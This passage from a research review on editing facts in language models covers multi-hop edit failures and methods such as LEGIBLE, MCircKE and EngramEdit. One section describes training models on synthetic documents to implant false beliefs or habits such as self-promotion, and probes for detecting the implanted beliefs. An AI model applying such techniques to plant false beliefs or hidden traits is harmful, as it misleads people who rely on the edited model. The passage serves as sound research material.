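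It is less clear that the second tree erased the first. The models also lost a grouping within a few hundred steps when only ordinary text followed, so the first might have faded anyway. It is more interesting that the models learned the second tree less well, because something from the first must have remained in the weights after the old grouping stopped affecting the answers. If they also learned it less well after a first tree with unrelated names, the cause would be the extra round of nonsense text and not the conflict.

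The second tree also gave the entities new shared properties without contradicting the old ones. This is more like a zoologist regrouping animals by a newly discovered trait than like someone narrowing the definition of "publisher".

Groupings in the prompt had a stronger effect. The researchers taught Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B one set of groups, then gave them prompts whose examples implied another. As the examples accumulated, the models began to extend a new property according to the prompt's groups instead of the trained ones. A new definition in the prompt had much less effect in ConceptEdit and RelEdit, where models still accepted most of the old members. This may be because the Pythia and OLMo prompts listed the properties of every entity, while the benchmarks gave a one-line definition. It may also be because the models learned the invented groups in a few thousand training steps, whereas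 text about islands and generals appeared throughout training.

### Changing a belief with documents

If a model builds its categories from many consistent statements, supplying many more is the natural way to revise one. Synthetic document training does this for facts. Slocum and colleagues tested it for what they call "belief depth" and found that it worked better than AlphaEdit or prompting. A belief is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it learned in ordinary training.

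The researchers gave a language model a long description of a world in which the false fact was true. The model proposed kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised them. The researchers put a tag at the start of each of the 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model trained on the documents tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

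A ROME-type edit changes particular MLP matrices, while training on documents can change the model wherever that helps it predict them. These documents mention the fact in many contexts and under many names. The two methods therefore also differed in the text they used. For AlphaEdit, the researchers split the description into single-sentence claims, which provided far less text than the 40,000 documents used for training. When they trained a model on paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the belief generalised less well. The variety of the text may therefore explain as much of the difference in results as the way the weights changed.

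The internal evidence is mixed. A probe for true and false statements usually classified the new claim as true and the old one as false, after both document training and convincing prompts. But the prompted models gave up the claim under pressure, so passing this test doesn't show that a belief is deep. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to find the false ones, testing each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes found most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the facts they found, because the probes may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary text.

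Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on the definition of a category. The 24 facts in the main comparison were events, technical claims and laws of nature. To teach the narrower definition of "publisher", the documents would have to apply it consistently without naming any book press. This departs from the usual method, which works partly by spelling out what follows from the fact.

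### One model for many beliefs, and a side effect

Document training normally needs a new run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They wrote documents for about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on them, placing the relevant fact in the tags before each document. They then put new false facts in the tags.

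A response counted as belief only if it acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The 0.09 understates how often the original model went along with a fact in the tags, because it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on facts from two public datasets. When challenged repeatedly, the trained model gave up its beliefs more often than models trained separately on documents about each fact.

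An experimenter could test hundreds of definitions this way, putting each in the tags in turn, without retraining the model. Changes in the model's answers about instances would show how it uses a definition it treats as its own knowledge, but not where the old definition is stored.

Document training can also change a category unintentionally. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that such training weakens a model's distinction between real and invented things. They trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it habits such as self-promotion, then asked it about entities that the documents never mentioned. Before the training, the model's average probability that an entity was real was 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for invented ones. Afterwards the gap was 31 points. The model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company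 from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53 per cent chance of being real, up from 3 per cent.

The researchers call this "reality drift". The documents present their invented entities as real, and the model seems to treat other invented entities as real too. This is a clear case of spillover, since nothing in the documents implies that the Tyrell Corporation exists.

They reduced the drift by training on the documents before the model became a chat assistant. They took the version of the model without assistant training, trained it on the documents, and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant:

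new weights = assistant weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

With this method, called grafting, the gap between real and made-up entities was 70 points. Belief in the documents' own entities stayed as strong as before, at 98 per cent compared with 95. The same documents therefore did much less damage when the training didn't act directly on the assistant's weights. In Llama 3.3 70B, however, the intended habits came through much more weakly with grafting (42.5 against 74.6 on a 100-point scale).

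### When a second step uses an edited fact

If a model infers that a reclassified cobra barks by going from "cobra" to "dog" and then from "dog" to "barks", it is making a two-step inference through the category. Most research on such inferences uses people and countries. For example, researchers edit a model to make someone a citizen of Japan, then ask it for the head of state of that person's country. The model has to identify the country as Japan and then recall Japan's head of state, usually without writing "Japan".

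The order of the layers matters because a later layer can use an earlier layer's output, but not the reverse. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J at different depths and tested the results on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine an edited fact with others. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

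| Edited layers | First fact edited: direct question | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: direct question | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

Edits at layer 20 were weaker in general, so the two-step score is best measured relative to the direct score. When the first fact was edited, the two-step score was 31 per cent of the direct score at layer 5 and 10 per cent at layer 20. When the second fact was edited, it was 5 per cent at layer 5 and 36 per cent at layer 20. This is what one would expect if the model retrieves the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. An edit to the second fact at layer 5 comes too early, because the model has not yet identified the entity that fact is about.

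He and colleagues also tried writing the same edit into several layers at once. The average two-step score was 31.6 with six layers, compared with 16.1 for layer 5 alone. All the gain came from edits to the second fact, where the correct answer is the newly inserted word itself. A model that produced this word too readily would score well on these questions, and the edited model showed signs of doing so. On a separate test of neighbouring facts, the share for which it still preferred the old answer fell from 76 to 17 per cent. The researchers stopped at six layers because of failures like this, and they advise editing fewer layers when side effects matter more than multi-step answers.

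### A memory that every step reads

In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) built small transformers that made it possible to control whether later steps in a computation read an edited part of the model. The models learned an artificial network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations from scratch. Some ran through 12 layers once, and others ran through the same three layers four times. Half of each kind also had a separate memory of small networks, called experts, which the model read at three points during every computation.

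Niu changed the first fact in a two-step chain and checked that the model gave the new answer when asked about that fact directly. The table shows how often the model also updated its answer to the two-step question correctly, across five training runs of each design.

| | No separate memory | Separate memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, used once | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
| 3 layers, used four times | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

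Every model with a memory did better than every model without one. Repeating the layers made little difference by comparison, even though those models used the same weights at every step.

The models with both a memory and repeated layers answered a two-step question by making two single lookups in a row. When Niu replaced the input to the memory at the second lookup with the input from a question about a different intermediate entity, the answer changed to match in 92 to 99.5 per cent of cases. Each fact also depended mainly on one expert, and the model used the same expert whether the fact was the answer to a direct question or the second step of a chain. The two-step question had no separate copy of the fact to use, so editing the stored fact affected the answers to both kinds of question.

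Before the edit, the ordinary 12-layer model's answers to the two-step questions in this test looked just as correct as the other models', but it had not learned to combine facts in new ways. Niu describes its answers as memorised. Editing the single fact changed some of them, mostly through general disruption, but almost never to the right new answer, as we would expect from separate storage.

In the models with both memory and repeated layers, edits changed about 0.1 per cent of unrelated facts. Among facts that depended on the same expert as the edited fact, about 5 per cent changed when their activations had little in common with those of the edited fact, and 50 per cent when the cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.6. The models therefore had both shared and overlapping storage. With 13 experts instead of 128, so that many more facts had to use each one, edits still spread to 78 per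 cent of the two-step questions on average.

Niu makes no claim about language models trained on ordinary text. The edits also changed different kinds of weights in the models with a memory than in those without one. The models with repeated layers did not get an equally thorough search for the best place to edit, so some of their poor results might come from editing unsuitable weights.

### Writing a fact so that the next step can read it

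Ordinary language models seem to have the same problem. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) used 213 two-step questions whose answer was never the inserted word, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating it. After fine-tuning on the new facts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new fact almost every time when asked directly, but answered only 30 per cent of the two-step questions correctly. With its original facts, it had answered 54 per cent of the same questions correctly. With CaKE, a method that adds practice questions written by another language model, the figure was 27 per cent.

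Shi then examined the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", where the second step should get "Japan". At layer 24 of 28, this activation was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23 per cent of questions before the edit and in only 38 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning had trained the model to output "Japan" at the end of a sentence, usually without changing what the second step received.

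To test this, Shi replaced the activation with the one the original model computes for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28 per cent to about 55 per cent, regardless of which existing training method had made the edit. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The second step evidently still worked but had been getting the wrong input.

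Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds this condition to the fine-tuning loss:

reading loss = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's activation at the end of the phrase about Lena Hart's country, and e is the original model's activation for "Japan". Another term keeps the corresponding activations for three other people unchanged. LEGIBLE raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 71 per cent, above the model's accuracy when using its own knowledge. It protected similar facts less well. The edited model retained only 66 per cent of the facts it had known about other subjects of the same relation, compared with 42 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

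Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, explain the failure differently. They think an edit also has to change the connections that carry a fact to later steps. Their method, MCircKE, runs a model on two versions of a chained question with different subjects and estimates how much each connection between components contributes to the difference in the answers. It keeps the few thousand strongest connections, which the researchers call a circuit, and fine-tunes only the components in it. They compared this with other choices of what to train in GPT-2 Large, using 1,000 test cases:

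| Trained components | Edited fact, asked directly (%) | Multi-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| MLPs only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| Whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| Circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

On the full benchmark of 3,000 cases, the circuit method answered 50 per cent of the multi-step questions, compared with 35 per cent for CaKE and 15 per cent for ROME. Its lead over CaKE was much smaller in GPT-J (59 against 56 per cent).

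The comparison favours the circuit because the method finds it using a question that already chains the facts together. This question reveals which inference matters, even though the training itself uses only the single edited fact. An editor who redefined "publisher" wouldn't know in advance all the questions that the new definition should affect.

The results also don't show that the old connections were faulty. Shi restored much of the lost accuracy by replacing one activation, without changing any connections. Training the circuit might work for the same reason, by putting the new entity where the second step can use it. In GPT-2 Large, MCircKE made the new intermediate entity much more prominent in the model's activations. Zhao and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models than Shi did, so each explanation could be right for different models.

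### Editing a memory outside the transformer

Some recent language models also have a separate memory, but they look things up in it by wording. The memory stores a vector for each of a huge number of short word sequences, and the model adds a sequence's vector to its computation whenever that sequence appears in the text. *EngramEdit* changes only these vectors. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it on LongCat-Flash-Lite.

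The method first finds the change to the memory's output that would produce the new answer, using several wordings of the fact. It then divides this change among the stored vectors. If row p of a matrix A marks the sequences that wording p looks up, and row p of B is the change it needs, the updates U minimise

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The penalty λⱼ is higher for short and common sequences, which many unrelated texts also look up. Suppose a wording contains a rare sequence with a penalty of 1 and a common one with a penalty of 9. The solution gives the rare sequence 9/19 of the required change and the common one 1/19.

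After 2,000 successive edits, the model preferred the new answer for 97 per cent of unseen paraphrases, compared with 67 per cent for the best competing method. Its score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent. The edits depend heavily on the lookup. About 2 per cent of paraphrases contained none of the edited sequences for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures. Switching off the updates for a fact mostly removed the new answer, while switching off the same number of other updates had no effect.

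On multi-step questions, EngramEdit did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer at once, but its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best competitor when the model could reason in writing first. Cai and colleagues explain that the written steps contain the names of the intermediate entities, which trigger the edited vectors. A fact stored under "Japan" can't affect the answer to a question about Lena Hart's country until "Japan" appears in the text.

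A model with an edited entry for "cobra" should handle the reclassification well, because it could write that a cobra is a dog and then use its stored facts about dogs. A new definition of "publisher" would be harder to apply. The model doesn't look up the entry for "publisher" when it reads "Victoria University Press", so it would use the new definition only after writing the word "publisher". If it wrote "Victoria University Press is a publisher", it would already have classified the press by the old definition.
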